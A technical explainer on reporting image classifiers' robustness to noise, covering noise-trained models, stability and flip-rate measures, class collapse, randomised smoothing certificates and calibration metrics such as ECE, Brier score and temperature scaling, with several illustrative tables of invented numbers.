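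| Training of the ResNet-50 | Clean ImageNet | All ImageNet-C | Without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
| Gaussian noise at the benchmark's five levels | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |

Training at σ = 0.5 improved accuracy on blur, weather and digital corruptions by 4.8 points, although none of them were used in training. The researchers chose this σ by its ImageNet-C score, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on a new benchmark. Training with speckle also generalised, raising accuracy on all of ImageNet-C to 46.4%, but part of that gain may come from the benchmark's shot noise, which resembles speckle.

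The noise-trained network beats AugMix by 1.1 points on all of ImageNet-C but trails it by 3.3 points when the noise types are excluded from the test. Working back from the averages, its accuracy on the noise types alone was about 59%, against 40% for AugMix and 27% for ordinary training. The noise-trained network is therefore the better choice where Gaussian noise is expected in practice, while the last column is the one to use for comparing how well the methods cope with unfamiliar corruptions. Rusak and colleagues warn readers clearly by putting scores in brackets when training included a corruption from the test set.

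Wiemann and colleagues also found that training with Gaussian noise lowered average error on CIFAR-100-C from 52.6% to 47.5% across all corruption types, and from 47.1% to 43.2% with the noise types excluded. These figures imply a reduction of about 10 points on the noise types alone, so the benefit was much larger there, but error also fell on the other corruptions on average.

The DLR study, from January 2026, asks how much noisy training data a network needs. It trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with noise in 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the training images, and repeated each setting ten times. These are its intensities:

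| Corruption | Mild | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, total fraction | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Gaussian blur, σ of the blur | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The study's table lists a salt-and-pepper fraction of 0.05 as mild and 0.1 as moderate, but in the table's caption 0.1 is labelled "mild". The caption is probably wrong, because 0.05 is the low intensity in the rest of the text.

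With salt-and-pepper noise at 0.2 in every test image, networks trained only on clean images scored about 25%. With noise in 10 to 20% of the training images, accuracy rose to about 91% at all three intensities. This 66-point gain is far too large to come from the choice of seeds. On clean test images, networks trained at 0.05 stayed near 92%, and those trained at 0.2 fell only to about 91%. For Gaussian noise, adding noise to 5% of the training images already improved accuracy substantially, but accuracy stayed lower at σ = 0.5 than at the weaker intensities. The study's headline figure of 10% is therefore a rough guide rather than a measured threshold.

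The paper tested each network on the noise type and intensity used to train it. Where some captions refer to a "maximum noisy test set", they mean that every test image had the training intensity, not that it had the strongest one. The results therefore show how well a network adapts to noise it was trained on, but not whether training on salt-and-pepper noise would help against speckle, or whether training at 0.05 would help at 0.2. The paper also concludes that the networks were most robust to salt-and-pepper noise, but its strongest Gaussian setting has a much larger squared error than its salt-and-pepper noise.

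Training on noisy images can affect a model's scores more than its architecture does. To compare architectures, the tester should train both models with the same noise or both without it. For each model, the report should list the types and intensities of noise used in training and the share of training images that were noisy. It should also give separate scores for noise that was used in training and noise that was not.

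That is often impossible for models trained on pictures from the web, because nobody has counted how many of those pictures are grainy. *Response Wide Shut?* suggests that vision-language models withstand many corruptions because those corruptions are common in their training data. A sweep can still show which of two such models works better under noise, but it can't show whether the difference comes from the architecture or the training data.

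## Reporting whether the predicted class stays the same

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy under noise, yet when someone photographs the same object repeatedly, one may make the same mistakes every time while the other changes its answer from picture to picture. Papers use "stability", "consistency" or "agreement" for how often the answer stays the same, but these words can refer to three different measures.

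### Three measures of agreement

Suppose a classifier labels 20 noisy copies of one image, each made with a separate noise draw at the same intensity. It predicts class A for 12 copies and class B for 8, and it predicts B for the clean image.

- **Agreement with the clean prediction** is the share of draws that give the clean image's class: 8/20 = 0.40. It equals 1 minus the flip rate, which is 0.60 here.
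- **Majority share** is the share of the most frequent class: 12/20 = 0.60.
- **Pairwise agreement** is the share of all pairs of draws that give the same class. Twenty draws form 190 pairs. The 12 draws for A form 66 matching pairs and the 8 for B form 28, so the result is 94/190 = 0.49.

The table adds four other invented images with 20 draws each.

| Predictions under noise | Clean prediction | Agreement with clean | Majority share | Pairwise agreement |
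|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 A, 8 B | B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 12 A, 8 B | A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 12 A, 8 different other classes | A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 20 A | A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 A | B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the noise always changes the prediction to the same new class. Reporting only the flip rate would make this image look extremely unstable, while reporting only pairwise agreement would make it look perfectly stable.

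Agreement with the clean prediction is the right measure of how noise affects a known result. Pairwise agreement suits a camera that never takes a clean picture, because it estimates how often two noisy pictures of the same scene get the same label. Majority share matters when the system takes several pictures and uses their most common label.

Measured majority share also depends on the number of draws. If a classifier is equally likely to predict A or B, its true majority share is 0.50, but the average measured value is 0.75 with two draws, 0.69 with five and 0.59 with 20. The measured value is too high because the tester identifies the majority class from the same predictions used to calculate its share. The other two measures don't have this bias, so even two draws per image give an unbiased estimate of average pairwise agreement.

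### Which changes count as flips

Some flips correct errors, so Saxena and colleagues count harmful flips (right to wrong) separately from helpful ones (wrong to right). On MMBench, averaged over models and corruptions, 1.79% of answers flipped harmfully and 1.05% helpfully at low severity, a net loss of 0.74 points. At high severity, 6.33% flipped harmfully and 1.78% helpfully, a net loss of 4.55 points. As severity increases, harmful flips outnumber helpful ones by a wider margin, and the drop in accuracy becomes a larger share of the total flips.

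Papers define "flip rate" differently. Elsewhere in the same benchmark, the answer-flip rate includes only harmful flips. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026), a study of brain-scan diagnosis, counts every change, including a change to or from "unsure". It also reports the share of initially correct cases that become wrong or unsure. The flip rate is a percentage of all cases, while this second figure is a percentage of the initially correct ones. If 90 of 100 clean predictions are correct and noise makes 9 of those wrong or unsure, 9% of all cases flip harmfully, but the second figure is 10%.

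### ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich's second benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures whether small changes to an image alter the prediction. For each photograph, it has sequences of more than 30 frames. In most sequences, such as those that slowly rotate the image, each frame differs slightly from the one before, and the benchmark compares the predictions for neighbouring frames. The Gaussian and shot noise sequences start with the clean image, and each later frame applies new noise to that image. The benchmark compares the prediction for each noisy frame with the prediction for the clean one, so its "flip probability" for noise is an ordinary flip rate.

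ImageNet-P's "Flip Rate" is this probability divided by AlexNet's, which is 23.65% for Gaussian noise, 30.06% for shot noise and 18.65% for speckle. A ResNet-50 has similar Flip Rates for Gaussian noise (59%) and shot noise (58%), but multiplying by AlexNet's values gives flip probabilities of about 14.0% and 17.4%, so its predictions change more often under the benchmark's shot noise.

A second score, the top-5 distance, is for systems that show users a list of suggestions, such as a plant identification app. It adds up how many places each of the top five classes moves, counting every place below fifth as sixth.

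| Change in the list | Top-5 distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The fifth class drops out | 1 |
| The first two classes swap places | 2 |
| A new class enters at the top and pushes the others down | 5 |
| The five classes reverse their order | 12 |

AlexNet's average distance under Gaussian noise was 4.77. A ResNet-50's was 82% of that, or about 3.9, so even this faint noise changed the order of the list considerably.

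A change to a network can improve one score and worsen the other. Batch normalisation rescales signals inside a network. Adding it to VGG-19 lowered the mean Flip Rate over ten perturbations from 66.9% to 65.1%, but raised the mean top-5 distance from 78.6% to 80.5%. The 2019 paper concludes that batch normalisation made the network less robust to perturbations, which is true only of the second score. Under Gaussian noise alone, both scores improved.

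### Accuracy and consistency can rank models differently

Shen and colleagues measured accuracy and how often the prediction matched the one for the clean image, over their full scale of visual change. Under Gaussian noise, a vision transformer called Tian_DeiT-B was more accurate than Singh-ConvNeXt-L-ConvStem, a large convolutional network trained to resist attacks, but its predictions changed more often. The choice between them may therefore depend on whether the user needs correct labels or stable predictions.

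Accuracy sets only loose limits on consistency. If a model is right on 85% of clean images and 70% of noisy ones, at least 15% of its predictions must have changed. It must also have classified at least 55% of the images correctly both times (85 + 70 − 100 = 55), and those predictions can't have changed. Agreement with the clean prediction can therefore be anything from 55% to 85%. A model with very high clean accuracy also has more correct predictions that noise can change, which is one way the more accurate of two models can be less consistent.

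The comparison with people is harder to interpret because no participant saw the same photograph twice. Human consistency had to be measured by comparing one person's answer on the clean image with another's on the noisy one, so some of the apparent inconsistency is probably disagreement between people. Three of the 21 networks were at least as consistent as the human participants at every level of Gaussian noise, though none matched human accuracy over the whole range. Under very light noise, all the networks were more consistent than people.

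### Collapse into one class

A model that gives every noisy image the same class has perfect pairwise agreement, and real networks have come close to this. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) tested three early networks on images from 16 categories with uniform noise, which shifts each pixel value by a random amount between −w and +w. At w = 0.1, GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 34.0% and AlexNet's from 70.0% to 19.3%, while people's fell only from 80.5% to 75.1%. At w = 0.6 and above, GoogLeNet and AlexNet answered "bottle" for almost every image. Noise at w = 0.6 has a standard deviation of 0.35 before clipping, slightly less than ImageNet-C's strongest Gaussian noise.

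Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found the same behaviour in a newer network, ResNet-152. It answered almost only "bottle" under strong uniform noise, and mostly "dog" or "bird" under a different distortion, while human participants still spread their answers over all the categories. The experiment reduced the images to grey and to 30% contrast before adding the noise, so it might take stronger noise to make a network favour so few categories on ordinary photographs.

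Both studies measured the collapse with the entropy of the predicted classes,

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of predictions that go to class k. With 16 equally frequent classes, H is 4 bits. If one class gets every prediction, H is 0. Raising 2 to the power H gives a more readable figure, the effective number of classes in use. This table uses invented numbers for a test set with ten equally common classes.

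| σ | Frog | Bird | Cat | Other seven together | Entropy | Effective number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 70% | 3.32 bits | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 14% | 11% | 56% | 3.24 | 9.5 |
| 0.2 | 38% | 19% | 10% | 33% | 2.77 | 6.8 |
| 0.4 | 62% | 20% | 8% | 10% | 1.80 | 3.5 |

The counts are worth printing alongside the entropy because they show which class the model over-predicts. They also prevent a common misreading of accuracy by class, in which a class seems to resist noise best because the model assigns so many images to it. Suppose there are 1,000 images of each class and the model recognises 97% of the frogs at σ = 0.4. If it also labels 5,230 other images as frogs, only 16% of its "frog" predictions are correct.

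Collapse can also make pairwise agreement rise again at high noise after falling at moderate noise, so testers should check the class counts before calling such a rise a recovery. Agreement with the clean prediction can help reveal the collapse, because under complete collapse it drops to the share of clean images that were already predicted as the absorbing class.

*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) found that on CIFAR-10, labels concentrated on fewer classes, which it calls attractors, as Gaussian noise grew stronger. Changes in brightness had little effect. It plots each class's share of the labels from largest to smallest, with one line per severity level. A steeper line means the labels are concentrated on fewer classes. The plot works even with 1,000 classes, when a table of counts would be too long.

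Researchers don't agree on why one class is predicted most often. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that a network's output often approaches a constant as images become less like its training data, and that this constant is often close to the best guess the network could make without seeing any image. But Geirhos and colleagues found in 2017 that the favoured classes differed between networks and distortions and didn't match how common the classes were in training. The two findings may be compatible, because if the constant gives all classes nearly equal probabilities, a tiny difference is enough to make the same class the top prediction every time.

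### A table of right, wrong, stable and unstable

The tester can combine correctness and stability by sorting the images into four groups. The invented numbers below are for 1,000 images, with 20 noise draws per image at one intensity. An image counts as stable if at least 18 draws give the same predicted class, and as correct if its most frequently predicted class is the true one.

| | Stable | Unstable |
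|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 720 | 95 |
| **Wrong** | 110 | 75 |

Taking several pictures and using the most frequent class would usually give the right answer for the 95 images in the upper right, but it would only repeat the mistake for the 110 in the lower left. A safety check that takes a few pictures and raises an alarm when the predicted classes differ would also miss most of these 110 errors, which make up 59% of all misclassified images.

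It helps to split the stable errors by whether the model classified the clean image correctly. Perhaps the model already misclassified 60 of these images without noise, and the noise moved the other 50 from the right class to a wrong one. The noise caused only those 50 errors. Those images have a flip rate close to 1, even though their predictions hardly vary between draws.

### What 20 identical predictions prove

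An average over thousands of images can be precise with very few draws per image, but a claim about a single image rests only on that image's draws. Suppose all 20 draws give class A. If the true probability of A is p, the chance of this result is p²⁰. The exact 95% binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its lower limit is the p at which p²⁰ = 0.025, about 0.83. Twenty identical predictions therefore support only the claim that the classifier would choose A at least 83% of the time.

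With 100 identical predictions, the limit rises to 96%. Supporting "at least 99%" takes 368 identical predictions, and "at least 99.9%" takes almost 3,700.

| Draws for class A | 95% interval for the true share |
|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 36% to 81% |
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% |

The 12 draws for A in the opening example aren't even enough to conclude that A is the more likely class. Twenty flips of a fair coin split 12 to 8 or more unevenly about half the time. With two competing classes, at least 15 of 20 draws must give the same class for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

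These limits matter most when the tester picks out individual images after the sweep. Among 1,000 images that each have a true 90% probability of keeping their class, about 120 will keep it in all 20 draws by chance. A list of "perfectly stable" images would include them, and some would flip in the next test. The four-group table has the same problem, because an image with a true majority share of 80% passes the 18-draw rule about 21% of the time.

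### From vote share to a guaranteed radius

The vote share under Gaussian noise can also support a guarantee against attacks. The method, randomised smoothing, replaces the ordinary classifier f with a voting classifier g. For an image x, g(x) is the class that f is most likely to predict when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to x. If p is the probability of that class and p is above one half, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change to x shorter than

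R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter g's prediction. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

The proof for two classes has four steps:

1. An attacker moves the image by δ, so the cloud of noisy copies moves by δ as well. The prediction changes only if class A's share of the new cloud falls to one half or less.
2. Nothing is known about f except that A had a share p of the old cloud. The proof therefore looks for the worst possible f, the one that gives A the smallest share of the new cloud.
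3. The worst f gives A the points that are most typical of the old cloud compared with the new one. These are all the points on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Since A has the share p of the old cloud, this boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x.
4. Moving by δ towards the boundary reduces A's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ), where |δ| is the length of δ. This stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

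The same formula gave the distance to a flat boundary in Ford and colleagues' example. Here a flat boundary is the worst case, so the formula holds for any f, including a large neural network.

The tester doesn't know p and has to use its lower confidence limit instead. The next table shows the best case, in which every draw gives the same class. It uses the 95% interval from above and σ = 0.1.

| Draws, all for one class | Lower limit for p | Guaranteed radius |
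|---|---|---|
| 20 | 83.2% | 0.10 |
| 100 | 96.4% | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 99.63% | 0.27 |
| 100,000 | 99.996% | 0.40 |

Taking 5,000 times as many draws makes the radius only four times as large. Even the largest radius, 0.40, is small for a 224-by-224 colour image. An attacker who spreads a change of that length evenly over all 150,528 values can shift each by only 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level.

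Cohen and colleagues used 100 draws to choose the class and then 100,000 new ones to estimate p. Separate draws avoid the bias of picking the winner and measuring its share on the same votes. They allowed a 0.1% chance of error per image. With a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images and σ = 0.25, the voting classifier was right on 67% of a sample of ImageNet photographs, and right with a guaranteed radius of at least 0.5 on 49%. Each image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes an estimate that needs less computation, gives a total of more than 1,500 hours for all 50,000 validation images. An ordinary sweep with 20 draws per image can't replace this procedure.

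### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a single prediction by f. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) explains that a small change to an image can alter f's output arbitrarily but can't alter the distribution of noisy copies much. In the opening example, f predicts B for the clean image, while most noisy copies get A. A company that uses f without voting can't claim the radius, however high the vote share is.

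The random draw has to be Gaussian, with the same σ for every image. You can clip the noisy values to the range 0 to 1 afterwards. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that any fixed step after the draw preserves the guarantee, since it is applied identically to the original and the attacked image. Clipping, rounding and conversion to greyscale therefore count as part of f.

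Discarding some of the noisy copies can break the guarantee. Suppose a program discards nine out of ten copies because the classifier is unsure of them, and 90% of the rest get class A. The vote share among the kept copies is 0.9, but only 9% of all the copies were both kept and labelled A. Changing the image also changes which copies the program keeps, and the formula doesn't account for that.

Khilji and colleagues found this error in a published method that keeps only predictions with a confidence above 0.9. With σ = 0.25, the method's calculation reported a correct prediction and a radius above 0.5 for 60.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images. A valid calculation for the same filtered classifier, with the discarded draws counted in the total, gave 32.0%, and voting without a filter gave 39.2%. They also confirmed that a change smaller than the claimed radius altered the prediction for 12 of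 128 selected images. These images weren't a random sample, so the result doesn't estimate how common such failures are.

The formula doesn't work for the other two noise types either. Salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.1 leaves 90% of the values unchanged. If an attacker shifts every value slightly, noisy copies of the original and shifted images almost never coincide, so f could assign class A to the original's copies and class B to the shifted image's copies. Even a 100% vote share for A on the original therefore wouldn't guarantee the same class for the shifted image. Speckle noise leaves black pixels unchanged, so it can't hide a small change to one of them. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends smoothing to many other kinds of added noise, but each needs its own formula.

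### Plotting stability over a sweep

A plot of average agreement against noise intensity can hide images that consistently lose their predicted class. An average of 80% could mean that every image keeps its class in 80% of the draws, or that 80% of the images always keep their class and 20% always lose it. Voting over several noisy copies of each image would usually restore the clean prediction in the first case but would not help in the second.

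In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) made 100 noisy copies of each test image and recorded how many kept that image's predicted class. They tested both ordinary images and versions altered to fool the network. Their first plot averages over 125 cases per network. They warn that it is "heavily averaged", so they also drew a separate curve for every case.

A third plot sorted the cases from the highest share of unchanged predictions to the lowest. For OverFeat, an early ImageNet network, the sorted curves dropped sharply because in almost every case the noise draws either all kept the class or all changed it. The curves for handwritten digits fell much more gradually. The ImageNet result comes from only 25 photographs, each attacked with five target classes, so it may not hold for other images or newer networks.

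The sorted plot suits a noise sweep well:

1. For each image and intensity, compute the share of draws that agree with the clean prediction.
2. At each intensity, sort the images by this share, from highest to lowest.
3. Draw one curve per intensity, with the percentage of images on the horizontal axis and the share on the vertical axis.

The area under each curve is the average agreement, which is the figure usually reported. A sharp drop means that the noise changes the predicted class either in every draw or in none, depending on the image. A long slope means that for many images the class changes in only some draws. The caption should give the number of draws, because chance alone produces some slope. If every image had a true agreement of 80%, the measured agreement over 20 draws would mostly lie between 60% and 95%.

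The curves become crowded when there are many intensities. A heat map can instead show agreement as colour, with one row per image and one column per intensity. Sorting the rows by the first intensity at which agreement falls below 50% groups the most fragile images together, so the tester can check them for a shared cause, such as small objects or dark backgrounds.

Reporting the share of images that flip at least once is another way to keep unstable images from being overlooked. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) calls this share "image vulnerability" and reports it next to the flip rate over all trials. The share depends strongly on the number of draws per image. An image that flips 5% of the time has a 64% chance of flipping at least once in 20 draws and a 99% chance in 100, so the figure is comparable between studies only if they used the same number of draws.

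If the tester publishes how many draws the classifier assigned to each class for every image and intensity, along with the clean predictions and the true labels, readers can calculate all of these measures.

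## Reporting confidence under noise

Under noise, a classifier can keep the same predicted class while its probability for that class falls from 0.95 to 0.51. It can also switch to a wrong class and give that class a probability of 0.95. Flip rates and vote shares don't show these probabilities, so a noise sweep should report them too. Readers also need to know which probability the tester used, how they averaged it and how well it matches accuracy.

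### Which probability counts as confidence

Confidence normally means the largest class probability, but a curve labelled "confidence" may instead show the probability of the true class, or of the class the classifier predicted for the clean image. This table uses invented numbers for one picture of a dog, which the classifier mistakes for a cat even without noise.

| σ | Cat | Dog | Frog | Other classes | Largest probability | True class (dog) | Clean prediction (cat) |
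|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

As the noise gets stronger, the largest probability falls and then rises, the true class's probability rises and then falls, and the probability of the class predicted on the clean image falls at every step. At the strongest noise, the classifier gives a new wrong answer. A plot of the largest probability alone would hide this and suggest that the classifier had become more certain.

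The largest probability is the one to compare with accuracy, because it is what a user sees. The probability of the true class shows how much support the right answer still has, but it requires labels. The probability of the class predicted for the clean image needs no labels and can show that confidence in that class is falling before the prediction changes. If the classifier gets the clean image right, the last two probabilities are identical.

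### Why one image proves little

*Know What You do Not Know* opens with an example in which GPT-4V was asked what is on the sheep in a photograph. It correctly named the tag on the sheep's ear, with 95% confidence. At the second severity level of noise, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. This example shows that a model's confidence can stay high when its answer becomes wrong under noise, but not how often this happens.

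A curve of one image's confidence across many noise intensities doesn't show how the classifier behaves in general, because another image, or another noise draw on the same image, could give a different curve. If confidence varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.15, two independent draws at the same intensity typically differ by about 0.2.

To support a general claim, the tester can plot the median confidence over all test images, with a band from the 10th to the 90th percentile. A single image's curve can illustrate the result if the tester states in the caption how they chose the image.

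### Averaging over noise draws

Suppose a classifier gives class A a probability of 0.95 and class B 0.05 on half the noise draws for an image, and the reverse on the other half. The largest probability is 0.95 in every draw, so mean confidence is 0.95. But if the tester first averages each class's probability across draws, A and B both get 0.50.

Neither figure is wrong, but they describe different systems:

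- **Mean confidence** is right for a system that classifies one picture at a time. Its user sees 0.95 every time, even though the answer keeps changing.
- **The largest averaged probability** is right for a system that takes several pictures and averages the outputs before choosing a class. Its user sees about 0.5.

Mean confidence is never lower than the largest averaged probability, and the two are equal only if the same class comes first, or ties for first, in every draw. The difference, 0.45 here, is therefore a useful sign of disagreement between draws. It also depends on the number of draws, and is always zero with one draw, so the tester should state how many were used.

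Confidence and accuracy must come from the same system. Mean confidence should be compared with the accuracy of single predictions, and the largest averaged probability with the accuracy of the averaged prediction. Averaging usually raises accuracy, so comparing mean confidence with the accuracy of the averaged prediction can hide overconfidence.

### Confidence and accuracy at each intensity

The simplest test of calibration is to plot mean confidence and accuracy on the same axes. If confidence is higher, the classifier is overconfident on average. In the invented ten-class sweep from the opening section, confidence exceeds accuracy by 1 percentage point on clean images, 4 points at σ = 0.10, 17 at 0.20 and 45 at 0.40.

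Mean confidence can equal accuracy even when a classifier is poorly calibrated, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. Suppose a classifier is right 70% of the time both when its confidence is 0.9 and when it is 0.5. If the two cases are equally common, mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, although neither confidence value matches the accuracy.

The expected calibration error (ECE) avoids most of this cancellation. The tester sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the absolute gaps:

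ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |acc_b − conf_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, and acc_b and conf_b are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions at one noise intensity.

| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Absolute gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
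| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Above 0.9 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.060 |

The ECE is 0.125. Mean confidence is 0.805 and accuracy is 0.69, so the overall gap is 0.115. The ECE is slightly larger because the classifier is underconfident in the lowest bin, and this partly cancels its overconfidence in other bins when the overall gap is calculated. The ECE can't be smaller than the overall gap, so a paper that reports a smaller value contains an error or uses different predictions for the two figures.

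The ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) uses 15 bins of equal width, while other studies put an equal number of predictions in each bin. Small test sets also inflate the ECE, because chance differences between confidence and accuracy add to it. With 100 predictions split evenly across ten bins and a true accuracy of 70%, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would get an ECE of about 0.12. With 10,000 predictions, that falls to about 0.012.

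### Brier score and log loss

Two other scores use the true class of each image and need no bins. For one image, with p_k as the probability of class k, they are

Brier score = Σ (p_k − y_k)², summed over all classes, and

log loss = −ln p_true,

where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and p_true is the probability of the true class. The tester averages each score over the images, and lower is better. If a classifier gives probabilities of 0.62 for "cat", 0.30 for "dog" and 0.08 for "fox", the scores depend on the true class as follows.

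| True class | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Dog | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| Fox | 1.32 | 2.53 |

The Brier score and log loss are proper scores, which means that a classifier gets the best expected result by giving the true probabilities, but ECE is not a proper score. A classifier that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 has an ECE of zero, even though it ignores the image. Its Brier score of 0.90 and log loss of 2.30 are poor. In a noise sweep, a classifier whose outputs become uniform under heavy noise can therefore have a very low ECE.

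A few images whose true class gets a very small probability can dominate log loss. One image with a probability of 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the total, as much as 19 images like the cat above. The Brier score for one image can't exceed 2.

Published Brier scores also come in several versions. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) takes the square root of the average. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) prints a formula that divides the sum by the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, a score from that formula could never exceed 0.002, but the paper's ImageNet scores reach 0.9, so it must have used the plain sum.

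### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the most common way to correct a classifier's confidence after training. It divides the class scores by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. The developer chooses T to minimise log loss on validation images, which are usually clean.

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. In the cat example, T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.62 to 0.49, and T = 0.5 raises it to 0.80. "Cat" stays in first place either way, because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Temperature scaling therefore doesn't change accuracy or the flip rate.

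A single temperature T can't adjust for how noisy each image is. A value that corrects slight overconfidence on clean images will usually be too low for noisy ones, where overconfidence is greater.

Ovadia and colleagues measured this in 2019, using 20-layer residual networks for CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones for ImageNet. They applied 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities each. This table gives the quartiles of ECE over the corrupted versions of each test set. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks.

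| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling lowered all six figures for these networks, but on CIFAR-10 the ECE after scaling was eight times as high at the upper quartile as at the lower one. The ensemble did better, and Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit.

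### Networks that start out underconfident

Hekler and colleagues compared three recent designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin) on ImageNet-C, averaging expected calibration error (ECE) over 19 kinds of corruption at each severity level. ECE rose with severity for the older networks, as expected, but fell for the newer ones.

The newer networks were underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. As corruption increased, the newer networks' confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy, so the gap between the two narrowed. A falling ECE in a noise sweep may therefore mean only that accuracy has dropped to match confidence that was too low on clean images.

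Temperature scaling can worsen calibration for such networks. On clean images, it cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. But for EVA, scaling fitted on clean images raised the ECE by 0.018 at severity level 4 and 0.034 at level 5, compared with no scaling. These invented numbers show how that can happen.

| Test images | Accuracy | Confidence before scaling | Gap before | Confidence after scaling | Gap after |
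|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86% | 77% | −9 points | 86% | 0 |
| Moderate noise | 60% | 57% | −3 | 68% | +8 |
| Heavy noise | 40% | 43% | +3 | 54% | +14 |

Temperature scaling raises confidence to match accuracy on clean images, which removes the underconfidence that would have helped calibration under noise. A tester should therefore report calibration with and without scaling, and state the temperature T and the images used to fit it.

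The architecture alone doesn't seem to explain the newer pattern. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT to classify skin lesions, ECE rose with the error rate again. They suggest the newer pattern comes from pretraining on large amounts of similar data, though they didn't test this separately.

Calibration on clean satellite images can also be a poor guide to calibration on damaged ones. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 pretrained networks, keeping each one fixed and training a simple classifier on its output. On two sets of colour images, the average clean ECE was 0.023 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 0.024 for general-purpose ones. At severity level 3 of simulated cloud, it rose to 0.44 and 0.25 respectively. The satellite networks also became more overconfident than the general ones under each of the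 other kinds of damage, which included sensor noise.

Improving calibration under shift can worsen it on clean images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks and tested them on real shifts, such as new hospital scanners. Adding unrelated texture images to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images, improved single models' calibration under these shifts but worsened it on clean images for several tasks. For ensembles, the extra images often harmed calibration, and scaling each network separately before averaging worked better. The study didn't test synthetic noise, so a tester would have to check whether either method helps there.

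### Vision-language models

For a model that answers in words, the tester can use either the confidence percentage the model gives in its answer or the probabilities it assigned to the answer's tokens (words or pieces of words). The provider of a closed model may not release these probabilities, which leaves only the percentage.

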